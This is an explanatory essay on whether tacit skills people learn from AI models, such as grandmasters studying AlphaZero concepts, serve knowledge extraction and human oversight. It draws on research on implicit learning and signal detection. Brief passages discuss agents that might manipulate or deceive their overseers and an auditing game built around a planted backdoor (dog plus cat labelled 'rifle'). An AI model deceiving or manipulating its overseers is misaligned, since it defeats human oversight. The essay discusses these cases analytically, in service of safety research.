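# Does tacit human skill learned from AI models serve oversight and knowledge extraction?

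## What is tacit skill learned from a model, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Suppose a woman practises choosing between paired photographs of eyes and is told after each choice whether she was right. She continues until she is right 75% of the time. When asked what she looks for, she cannot say, or she names a feature that does not account for her choices.

Tacit skill is a reliable ability to discriminate or choose whose basis its holder cannot state. People learn much of it from practice and from one another, as in driving, telling faces apart and speaking their own language. They may now also be able to learn it from an AI model, a program that gets its abilities from data or from playing against itself rather than from hand-written rules. Some models outperform the best human experts at a given task, and their makers cannot tell how they do it simply by looking at the numbers inside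 them. Chess grandmasters have studied positions drawn from the workings of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, and eye doctors have practised on features that researchers found through an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into classes.

Such work has two aims, knowledge extraction and oversight. Knowledge extraction means getting out of a model what it has learned about the world that people don't know. Oversight means people checking a model's outputs or behaviour well enough to find and correct its errors. A skill that nobody has put into words may not serve either aim.

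### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." The standard example is a cyclist, who can ride even if she is quite wrong about how she keeps her balance. Polanyi argues that we attend to a whole while relying on its parts, and know the parts only through what they contribute to it. Attending to the parts directly spoils the performance. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to the movement of their lips and tongue will find that the word loses its meaning. Polanyi also counts recognizing a face, a species of insect or a disease as tacit knowledge, so his idea is close to the example of the woman with the photographs.

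An experiment that Polanyi takes from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary is closer still. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. The syllables were in plain sight, and a subject who knew which ones mattered could have watched for them. In another experiment that Polanyi cites, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so no hint would have helped them notice it. "Tacit" therefore covers cues that a person could notice but has not singled out, as well as cues that she cannot notice at all, and does not mean the same as "unconscious".

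Explicit knowledge is knowledge stated in words, numbers or rules that another person can check and apply. (Polanyi would add that the other person needs tacit understanding to apply them, which is true and does not remove the difference.)

The word "cannot" in Polanyi's formula covers several obstacles. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) points out that the dictionary defines "tacit" as what people do not say, while Polanyi uses it for what they cannot say. Collins then classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it, which gives three situations.

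Some knowledge is tacit because nobody has yet tried to state it, or noticed that there is anything to state. Collins calls this relational, or weak, tacit knowledge. It includes trade secrets and things an expert leaves out because she does not realise that the novice doesn't know them. One physicist building a new kind of laser knew that certain leads had to be short. He thought his were short enough, but the laser did not work. Physicists later understood the leads in terms of inductance and could specify that "short" meant eight inches or less.

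In other cases the holder cannot state the knowledge, but somebody else could. Collins calls this somatic, or medium, tacit knowledge, because the obstacle lies in human bodies and brains. Polanyi wrote down a formula for staying upright on a bicycle that gives the curve to steer for a given speed and angle of lean. No rider can apply it in time, though a machine might. Similarly, a touch typist may be unable to draw the keyboard.

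There is also knowledge that nobody can state by any means now foreseeable. Collins calls this collective, or strong, tacit knowledge, and it is found in the practices of a society. For example, everyone knows not to walk too close to strangers in the street, but how close is too close depends on the circumstances, and a rule for recognising those circumstances would need further rules.

Skills do not always fit neatly into one kind. An old warehouseman who can find any part in the store but could not list them has a somatic skill, yet his firm could replace it with a catalogue, so Collins discusses him under the relational kind. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says that the kinds feel the same to the person who has them and mostly occur together. A learner who says "I can't say how I do it" therefore gives only weak evidence of which kind of skill they have.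 The cue may be beyond description, or perhaps nobody has tried to describe it yet. With photographs of eyes, strong cases seem unlikely, since whatever the learner responds to must be somewhere in the picture.

Collins also allows that people make knowledge explicable when they build a machine that does the task. On that reading, anything learned from a model would be partly explicit from the start, because the model already does the task mechanically. The philosopher Tim Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) that this describes the task and not what the person knows, since a cyclist's knowledge is just as tacit if a robot can also ride. Thornton's view is the useful one for checking a skill, because a file of numerical weights is not a statement that another person can check and apply.

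### Knowledge extraction and the microscope

The best-known proposal for getting knowledge out of models is microscope AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) describes it as the view of Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. Olah confirmed the account in the comments and credited a colleague, Nick Cammarata, with the name. Researchers would train a model to predict something from a large body of data, but would not let it act. They would inspect it with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the numbers inside a network represent, and people would use the findings to decide what to do. Olah's example was Google Translate. People ordinarily use it to get translations, but a microscope would give them an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Olah did not expect microscopes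 to compete with AI agents, which are systems that act in the world by themselves, and he ranked microscope AI last of four benefits of interpretability.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, argued that a microscope is safer than an agent because it does not model the effects of its outputs. An agent that chooses outputs for their effects may manipulate or deceive people when a misleading output has better effects, but a microscope does not choose outputs this way. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, contrasted a microscope with an "oracle", a system that answers questions. An oracle needs some incentive to answer usefully, whereas a microscope does not, because people read its knowledge from its internals.

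A third commenter, Ofer, replied that a microscope also comes out of a training process that favours good predictions, so only the way people use it afterwards sets it apart, and the training itself needs to be safe. Byrnes also thought it an open question whether a safe training procedure exists. The argument is therefore conditional, and tacit skill makes the condition somewhat harder to meet, because people who practise on a model's answers are using its outputs. That seems harmless with a classifier of eye photographs, which has no representation of the people learning from it. But Byrnes's property would not hold for a system that could predict how its examples would change the people studying them.

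By 2025 the term had taken on a more modest meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses it for training a network on a data set and then applying interpretability methods to see which predictors the network has found. One example is a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, which researchers used to show how facial features affect those decisions. The paper also includes the work with chess grandmasters, although there the knowledge ended up in the players' choice of moves.

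That chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), has a notation for the knowledge that extraction targets. H is roughly what humans know and M is roughly what a machine knows, because Schut and colleagues use "knowledge" and "representational space" interchangeably. People and the machine share M∩H, while only people have H−M. Schut and colleagues say most interpretability research has looked only at M∩H, fitting what is in the model to concepts people already had. They want M−H, the machine-unique knowledge that a model represents and uses but people do not yet have.

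"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" acknowledges that communicating M−H, the knowledge a model has and humans lack, may require new language. The study avoided the need for it by relying on very strong chess players' ability to generalise from examples. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can transfer to another agent to help it solve a task, so a concept need not be put into words. Tacit skill thus serves as a shortcut for moving some of M−H into H, what humans know, without anybody having to describe it.

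However, this picture leaves out that a model also represents and uses things that are false, or true only of its training data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. That cue was in M and, until someone noticed it, outside H, but a person who learned to use it would have learned nothing about fish.

### What a checker must be able to do

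Oversight requires something different from extraction. A checker has to notice when a particular output is wrong without an answer key, so her skill has to extend to the cases where the model fails. She must also be right often enough when she disagrees with the model. If the model is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, overruling it at every disagreement lowers accuracy to 80%, so she needs some sense of when to trust herself over the model. To correct an error, she also has to supply the right answer or find out what went wrong inside the model.

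The "auditing game" that evhub describes is a demanding version of this. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must then say in words what the alteration was, using only the network's internals and without looking at its mistakes. Day-to-day checking may demand less, since a reviewer who flags the right scans for a second look is useful even if she cannot explain why.

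### Four tests

Between them the two aims put four demands on a skill:

- Audit: can someone other than its holder establish how good the skill is, where it fails, and whether it rests on an acceptable basis?
- Communication: can the holder, or a training course, bring other people to the same level?
- Scientific use: can researchers build on it, by deriving new predictions or connecting it with what they already know?
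- Catching errors: does the skill help its holder to find cases that the model gets wrong?

A skill can meet some of these goals and fail others because they have different requirements. An auditor can measure someone's accuracy using only a set of cases with known answers, so part of an audit can go ahead without her explaining her judgments. Scientists need the reason for a judgment, or at least a description of the cue behind it, before they can ask what causes that cue. Catching the model's errors requires neither, but the learner must disagree with the model where it is wrong. If someone learns to copy a classifier perfectly, an auditor can measure her accuracy, and the exercises that trained her may well train others, but she will never catch the classifier's mistakes. Putting her skill into words would not help her catch them, because a clearly stated rule can still be wrong.

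### Measuring a skill that nobody can describe

When learners cannot give reasons, experimenters have to judge their skill by their choices. In the simplest design, the two-alternative forced choice, the learner sees two items and says which belongs to a named class, so guessing scores 50% on average. A score above 50% is stronger evidence of skill when it comes from more trials. A pure guesser would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right (75%) about 2% of the time, but would almost never get 150 of 200 right, which is also 75%.

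Classifiers usually give each item a score rather than a choice. The common summary of these scores is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. If three diseased eyes score 9, 7 and 4 and three healthy eyes score 6, 3 and 2, the diseased eye scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An observer who saw these pairs and always chose the picture with the higher score would be right 89% of the time. The AUC therefore equals the forced-choice score of an observer with no preference for the left or right picture, so people and models can be compared directly.

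In many studies, though, people see one item at a time and answer yes or no, and then a lean towards "yes" muddles the percentages. D-prime corrects for this. It takes the hit rate (yes to a positive case) and the false-alarm rate (yes to a negative one), converts each into standard deviations on the normal curve, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

An observer with 75% hits and 25% false alarms has a d-prime of 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35. Another who says "yes" more readily, with 90% hits and 47% false alarms, has almost the same d-prime, 1.36, although she gets fewer answers right when half the cases are positive (71.5% against 75%). This correction for response bias assumes that the impressions made by the two classes follow normal curves of equal width. On that assumption, the first observer, who scores 75% on single pictures, would score about 83% in forced choice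 between pairs, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which task produced it.

All of these measures still need a standard for what counts as a right answer. A learner can be scored on whether her answer matches the model's, or on whether it matches an independently established fact, such as one from a patient's medical record. Schut and colleagues scored their grandmasters by agreement with AlphaZero's moves. This is a reasonable stand-in for the truth in chess, since AlphaZero plays better than any human, but its move is only evidence of which move is best.

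Scoring people against the model and scoring them against the truth can rank them in opposite orders. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Anna gives the same answer as the model every time, so she scores 100% against the model and 90% against the truth. Ben agrees with the model on the 90 cases it gets right and disagrees on the other ten, so he scores 90% against the model and 100% against the truth. Anna's ten mistakes are shared errors, cases that the model and the person checking it get wrong in the same way, and scoring against the model counts them as successes.

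## How can an experiment show that a learned skill is tacit?

A learner who classifies new photographs correctly has learned something, but her choices alone do not show what form the knowledge takes. She may have a complete rule that she could state. She may have a partial rule that fails on some photographs but works on enough of them to produce her score. Or she may be unable to state any basis for her choices, in which case her skill is tacit.

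Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967 for learning without awareness of what one is learning, and psychologists have argued since then over how to show that a learned skill is tacit. They mostly ask people what they know and how sure they are, and test them on new items.

### Reber's artificial grammars

Reber made strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which is a diagram of points and arrows with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a "grammatical" string, such as MTTV or VXM. Subjects memorised some of these strings without seeing the diagram. Reber then asked them to judge whether new strings fitted the rules. They judged 79% of the 44 test strings correctly, well above chance, but could not report the rules. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes this pattern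 as typical of such experiments.

The test strings were new, so subjects could not succeed just by recognising strings they had memorised. Reber concluded that people extract the rules unconsciously and have no access to them afterwards.

A harder test of transfer keeps the grammar and changes the symbols. When Reber switched subjects to a new set of letters in 1969, they made no more recall errors than before. Altmann and colleagues switched from letters to musical tones and still found a gain, though only of about 5% in correct classifications. Such results suggest that people learn something more abstract than particular letters. They are weaker evidence about whether people could put what they learned into words, because someone who has noticed that the first two symbols are never the same can both apply this rule to tones and state it.

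### Shanks and St. John's objection

Shanks and St. John argue that a person's poor report of what she has learned shows she is unaware of it only if the experiment meets two conditions. The Information Criterion requires experimenters to ask about the knowledge that actually produces the performance. The Sensitivity Criterion requires a test of awareness that detects all the relevant conscious knowledge. In practice, they accept a test that is at least as sensitive as the performance test.

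Their best illustration of the first condition comes from the 1950s. Experimenters asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to use more plural nouns, apparently without being able to say what prompted the murmur. Dulany showed in 1961 that they were instead trying to stay in the same category of things. A person who had said "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also a plural noun. She knew what she was doing, but an experimenter listening for the word "plural" would have marked her as unaware.

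The same mistake is possible with photographs of eyes. If a learner says that one side of the picture looks brighter, an experimenter who expects an answer about blood vessels may record that she cannot explain her choices. He first needs to check whether brightness predicts the right answer in those pictures.

In the grammar experiments, people may have relied on knowledge of letter pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, trained people on whole strings and then asked which letter pairs they recognised. Only 3 of the 25 pairs from training seemed less familiar than any new pair. People were also fairly good at rejecting ungrammatical strings with pairs that never occurred in training, scoring 22 on a scale where random answers give zero. They scored only 7 when the pairs were familiar but in the wrong places. We would expect this difference if people knew the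 pairs and little else.

The second condition matters because a question such as "What were the rules?" gives people far fewer cues than a string on a screen. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings could account for how well they classified whole ones. In one of their tests, people saw the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and judged which letters could come next. This test revealed more knowledge than free reports did, and by one analysis it was even more sensitive than the classification test.

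Reber and his colleagues answered such findings by arguing that a person may pick the right next letter because of unconscious knowledge, so the test does not measure awareness alone. Shanks and St. John think this unlikely when people have time to reflect, but concede that they may be wrong. They add that without such tests, researchers would have only verbal reports, and it is hard to see how they could meet the Sensitivity Criterion with those alone.

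Part of this dispute is about consciousness, but whether a skill is tacit depends on a narrower question, which is whether people can state what they know in a way that someone else can apply. Recognizing a letter pair as familiar does not yet meet that standard. Mathews and colleagues tested something closer to it in 1989. They interrupted people during training and asked them to tell an imaginary partner how to pick out the grammatical strings. The trained people then did better than others who had to work from those instructions, so the instructions conveyed only some of the skill, at least when nobody prompted the speaker. In an earlier experiment by Reber and Allen, people gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 judgments, most often by pointing to a letter pair. These skills seem to have been partly explicit, which tends to be missed when we ask only whether a skill is tacit.

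### Confidence ratings

Experimenters can also ask people how sure they are of each answer. Under the guessing criterion, a person has unconscious knowledge if she scores above chance on the trials she calls guesses. Suppose she calls 80 of 200 forced choices guesses and gets 52 of those 80 right. Someone who was really guessing would do that well only about one time in 200. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, an experiment on tones in speech, explains both this criterion and the zero-correlation criterion, under which knowledge counts as unconscious if a person's confidence is unrelated to her accuracy.

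People sometimes pass these tests for tacit knowledge. In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, subjects tended to choose the grammatical item even when they believed they were guessing. They were also quite likely to choose it when they were trying to pick the ungrammatical one. If they had consciously known which item was grammatical, they could have avoided it.

However, these methods test whether a person knows *that* she is right. *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars in the presence of a semantic reference field* calls this "judgment knowledge", and a person can have it without being able to state her reasons. Most people are certain when they recognise a friend's face but would struggle to say how they did it. That skill is tacit, yet it fails the guessing criterion because they don't think they are guessing. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out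 tacit skill. A positive result is useful evidence of it, though people may also say "guess" when they have a faint hunch.

The distinction also matters for oversight. A checker who is confident but can't explain why may still know when to overrule a model, but she can't use confidence as a guide if all her correct answers feel like guesses.

### Length, tilt and a diagonal boundary

Another line of research tries to design tasks that people cannot solve with a verbal rule. It rests on a theory usually called COVIS (competition between verbal and implicit systems), which Ashby, Alfonso-Reese and colleagues proposed in *A Neuropsychological Theory of Multiple Systems in Category Learning* (1998). In this theory, a verbal system tests rules that people can state, while an implicit system links what they see to a response with the help of the caudate nucleus, a brain structure. The implicit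 system needs prompt feedback.

To see what kind of task should engage each system, take lines that vary in length and tilt, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Lines in category A average 40 for length and 60 for tilt, and lines in category B the reverse. Within each category, longer lines also tend to be more tilted. On a graph of tilt against length, the categories form two narrow bands on either side of a diagonal. Four such lines show what happens to a person who uses one feature, with a cut at 50:

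| Length | Tilt | Category | "Short means A" | "Tilted means A" | Tilt minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | A | right | wrong | +20 |
| 60 | 80 | A | wrong | right | +20 |
| 40 | 20 | B | wrong | right | −20 |
| 80 | 60 | B | right | wrong | −20 |

A rule that uses only tilt or only length sorts two of the four lines correctly, while a rule that uses the difference between them sorts all four. Psychologists call this an information-integration task because the learner has to combine both features before deciding. *Categorization*, a review of research on animals and people, describes rotating the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. The boundary then becomes vertical and length alone separates the categories, which makes it a rule-based task. The rotation doesn't change how far apart the categories are or how tightly their members cluster.

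The diagonal rule is awkward to say because it compares an angle with a length. But it can be written down, and anyone with a ruler, a protractor and the right scales could apply it. In Collins's terms, a learner's knowledge of it would be somatic tacit knowledge.

A good score on the diagonal task does not prove that a learner has combined the features. The four lines above were chosen to include hard cases, but across all the lines in these categories, a single-feature rule gets well over half right, because most A lines are shorter than most B lines. *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning*, which uses categories with these averages in its simulations, puts the best possible score for such a rule at 78.5%. A learner who scores 75% could therefore be consciously following the rule "short lines are A".

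According to *Asking the right questions*, a review of these methods, Rosedahl and colleagues found that telling people the best strategy improved rule-based learning but not information-integration learning. This is one result that favours two systems. If it holds generally, a correct description of a diagonal category does not give a novice the skill. Ashby and Valentin, in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, call COVIS the most comprehensive and best tested theory of its kind, but Ashby helped create it.

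*Systems of category learning* (Newell, Dunn and Kalish, 2011) reviews what supporters of multiple learning systems often present as their best evidence, and asks whether multiple systems are the only viable explanation. Critics mainly worry that the tasks differ in difficulty. The diagonal task has two relevant features and the length task has one, so anything that makes learning harder may impair performance on the diagonal task more, even if one system learns both. Critics also report that in some supposedly implicit tasks, suitable questions show that people know enough to account for their performance.

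Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent test of this dispute, reported in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*. They gave some learners feedback after every trial and others only after each group of six trials. With rectangles that varied in size and density of dots, the delay lowered accuracy on the diagonal task from 82% to 71% but hardly changed it on the one-feature task (85% and 84%), which fits COVIS. They then compared the diagonal task with a verbal rule that also uses two features, such as "short, upright lines belong in category A". With lines, the delay harmed performance on both tasks similarly, which favours the critics. With the dotted rectangles, it harmed performance more on the diagonal task, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

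Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither side can easily explain the whole pattern. They raise the possibility that the dotted rectangles tempted people to use one feature even when the rule needed two. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* offers another explanation and argues that a single network can produce such differences if it learns both from the examples in its current input and through slow changes to its connections.

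So the kind of task alone does not show how a particular person solved it. In the first experiment by Edmunds and colleagues, a single-feature rule could have scored about 77% on the diagonal task, and the group with delayed feedback averaged less than that.

### Hegdé's mammogram experiment

In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers...*, Hegdé (2020) trained people with no medical background to say whether a breast X-ray showed cancer. This experiment is closer to the case of people learning from a classifier, though not as close as the title suggests. "Deep learning" here means that people learned from many labelled examples, as networks do. No network taught them, chose the images or supplied the answers, which came from a public database of mammograms with known diagnoses.

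Fourteen subjects completed the main experiment. In each trial, the subject saw one mammogram and pressed a button for cancer or no cancer. During training, a sound followed each correct answer, and silence meant the answer was wrong. The non-cancerous images were ambiguous enough that the patients had needed further examination. Hegdé set aside 48 images, half of them with cancer, for tests without feedback before and after training. Training continued in blocks of 48 trials until the subject reached a d-prime of at least 1.35, equivalent to 75% hits and 25% false alarms, in three consecutive blocks on the same day. This took 12 to 39 blocks, with an average of 24.7, or nearly 1,200 trials.

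All 14 reached the criterion, and each improved significantly from the first test to the last. The subject whose results Hegdé describes in detail was at chance before training and kept the trained level afterwards without feedback. To illustrate the range, one other subject had a d-prime of 0.12 in a single block before training, and another had 2.39 in a single block after it. These figures correspond to about 52% and 88% correct if the subjects didn't favour either answer. Three more people withdrew from this experiment while still below the criterion, so the method may not work for everyone.

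The test images did not appear in training, so the results are good evidence that people learned something general. The evidence is slightly weakened because some test images may have shown a breast whose other view was in the training set. The database has two views of each breast, and Hegdé describes setting aside images rather than breasts.

Was the skill tacit? The experiment cannot say, because Hegdé collected neither verbal reports nor confidence ratings. There are reasons to suspect that subjects could have said quite a lot. Hegdé chose two easy kinds of cancer, which tend to look like specks or clumps, and a layperson has words for both. Eye tracking showed that after training people tended to look at the cancerous region just before they answered. Three of them also had to click on the cancer, and their clicks moved closer to it. A person who can point to the place has already told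 a checker something useful. (Pigeons have learned to detect cancers in such images too, so the task can be done without words, but that does not show that people do it without words.)

Two smaller experiments added information after each answer. Eleven people who could look again at the image with the suspicious region outlined needed 14.9 blocks on average. Four who also saw the diagnosis and an explanation of the medical terms needed 10. Hegdé warns that the design cannot establish that the extra information caused the difference, and the screen was also sharper than in the main experiment. Still, the results give no sign that words hindered learning.

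A fourth experiment tested whether different people had learned to see the same thing. Four subjects who had trained with the outlined regions rated how different the two mammogram fragments in each pair looked. Three subjects' ratings matched the physical differences between the images better than chance. Hegdé cautiously infers that people learned similar patterns. The inference is weak because the analysis compared each person's ratings with the images and there were no ratings from before training, so ordinary eyesight might explain much of the agreement.

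### What a study of people taught by a model would have to measure

Hegdé's subjects became fairly good from labels alone. A study that teaches people with a model's help therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same images and feedback without that help. Otherwise researchers may attribute to the model an improvement that came from practice. The study also needs to test people on images from patients who do not appear in training, and to score their answers against the truth as well as against the model's answers.

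To find out whether the skill is tacit, experimenters have to ask the learner to report anything that helped her, then ask again while showing her images. They could show her parts of a picture, or pairs that differ in one feature, and ask which part or feature matters. In one conditioning experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, people seemed aware of 18% of the relationships they had learned when questioned only afterwards, but of 77% when also questioned during learning. The questions during learning had drawn their attention to the relationships, so experimenters could put such questions to a separate group and leave the main group undisturbed.

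Researchers then have to test the learners' explanations. Suppose a learner scores 80% and says that the blood vessels look straighter in one class. If software that classifies the images by straightness alone scores 79%, there is little reason to call her skill tacit. If it scores 60%, her explanation leaves out most of her skill. Software is a better check than a novice, who may apply a correct rule badly because judging straightness takes practice. Similar scores could still be a coincidence, so the study should include images on which her stated rule and the model's answer differ. Her choices on those images show whether she follows her own rule. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study left written comments that would allow some checking of this kind.

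Having learners rate their confidence on every trial would add the guessing test and also show whether they know when to trust themselves. But no set of questions can prove that a person has nothing to state, because a later experimenter may find a better question. The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013) traces much of the long controversy over implicit learning to this difficulty of defining something by an absence. A study can report only which questions were asked and how much of the skill the answers failed to explain.

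## What did chess and Go players learn from engines?

Chess programs, or engines, have been stronger than the best humans for decades, and players have mostly learned from them by checking their recommended moves in particular positions. Schut and colleagues went further by searching AlphaZero's network for ideas that do not appear in human games, then testing whether four of the world's best players could learn those ideas from examples. The 2023 preprint gives the results as percentages, and the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the underlying counts.

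### From activations to puzzles

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to try out sequences of moves and choose the most promising one. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes a position.

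Schut and colleagues focused on two late layers with 16,384 activations each. They had run positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one of these layers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857. The raw positions covered almost the same number, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the grandmasters'. This hints that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, though a direction is only a rough stand-in for an idea.

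They represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a position a score for that concept. To find the weights, they take a position in which the search clearly prefers one line of play to another. They then look for weights that score the preferred line higher at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

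Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and inferior lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small makes most of the weights zero, so that a concept depends on few activations. If a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 3 and 1 on the inferior one, all the weight would go on the second activation. As written, the formula allows every weight to be zero, so in practice the scores have to differ by some margin. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours.

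The comparison covers whole lines of play, so the weights capture something about a plan. For plans that work by preventing something, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality.

The starting positions favour difficult ideas because they are ones where two versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The versions are 75 rating points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. Even so, many of the resulting concepts are already familiar or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues apply two filters.

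The first filter keeps concepts that another network can learn. This student network is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions. Schut and colleagues train it on some of the concept's prototypes, which are positions whose preferred lines satisfy the same inequalities, and test it on others. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

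The second filter tests for novelty by comparing how closely one can rebuild a concept's weights from directions found in AlphaZero's games and from directions found in human games. A concept passes if AlphaZero's games always give the better fit. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters.

A concept can pass the novelty filter even if grandmasters know it. The filter compares two collections of games, and an idea that players understand but seldom use would rarely appear in theirs. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage. They count it as new if it applies those known concepts in unfamiliar situations.

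### Four grandmasters and 103 answers

The surviving concepts had no names or descriptions. Schut and colleagues turned the concepts' prototypes into puzzles, in which a player sees a position and has to find AlphaZero's move. The four grandmasters had all held world titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test.

In the first phase, the players solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. According to the preprint, they had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept, and Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases.

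| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint reports a score of 44% for the fourth player in the final test, which fits 7 out of 16. The journal version reports 7 out of 15 but a gain of 6 percentage points, which also fits 7 out of 16, so one of its figures is probably an error.

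All four players improved. Their total would rise this much about 2% of the time if the lesson had no effect, the two tests were equally hard, and the answers were independent. But five of the 11 extra solutions came from one player, who had solved none on the first test. The other three together improved from 33% to 49%, and a rise like that would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

The results for separate concepts are less certain than they look. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, but it depends on a few puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept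 and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

The study also had no control group of players who took both tests without a lesson in between, or who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions instead. Schut and colleagues did include a control of the second kind for their student networks, training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes did better than this control group when tested on that concept, but also when tested on random positions. So prototypes may be good teaching material for chess in general, and a grandmaster could benefit from them without learning the particular concept.

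Schut and colleagues raise the related possibility that the lesson primed players to look for strange moves. They think top players are less susceptible to this because they look for such moves anyway. Still, a player who has just missed most of the first puzzles could reasonably conclude that the obvious move is usually wrong, and that belief alone might help with the next set.

Scoring the players against AlphaZero's moves could also count a good answer as a failure, because other moves were equally good in some of the preprint's puzzles. One grandmaster disputes AlphaZero's choice.

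According to the preprint, Schut and colleagues marked a right move as incorrect if the player's stated reasoning was wrong. This makes lucky guesses less likely to inflate the scores, but it also gives no credit to a player who sensed the right move and gave a bad reason for it, so the scores partly measure what players could explain.

In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They may have learned to consider moves they would once have ignored, without learning to judge them. The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* explains the missed moves differently, arguing that strong players often recognize a familiar idea on the board but overlook a critical move later in the line. If so, the grandmasters may have already known some of the concepts and fallen short in calculation, where AlphaZero far exceeds them. Counting how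 often they mentioned AlphaZero's move before and after the lesson would help decide between these explanations.

### What the players could say

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts without words, but that does not mean that the players ended up with knowledge they could not state.

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, which puts a bishop on the natural square e3. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which provokes Black into chasing the bishop away with a pawn (9...h6). The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

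That pawn matters a few moves later. After 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4, White has given up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White is better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but lost if it is on h7. According to Lichess, another reason for the detour is that the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's attacking plans less effective.

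The plan is to provoke the pawn move first, because the queen sacrifice works only once the pawn has left h7. This is easy to put into words, and anyone with a board can check it. The grandmasters also wrote explanations like this. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move. One grandmaster explained that it stops a knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and helps prepare the pawn advance b4. He called that advance "not natural", and it does open up the position around White's own king.

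The concept that the two puzzles share is much harder to describe. Schut and colleagues suggest that it involves using the opponent's weaknesses tactically for strategic and preventive purposes, often while improving one's own pieces, but this description fits many good chess moves. They also mapped how the concept relates to named concepts and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrow it down only a little. They acknowledge that their description may be incomplete and that what the puzzles have in common may not be obvious.

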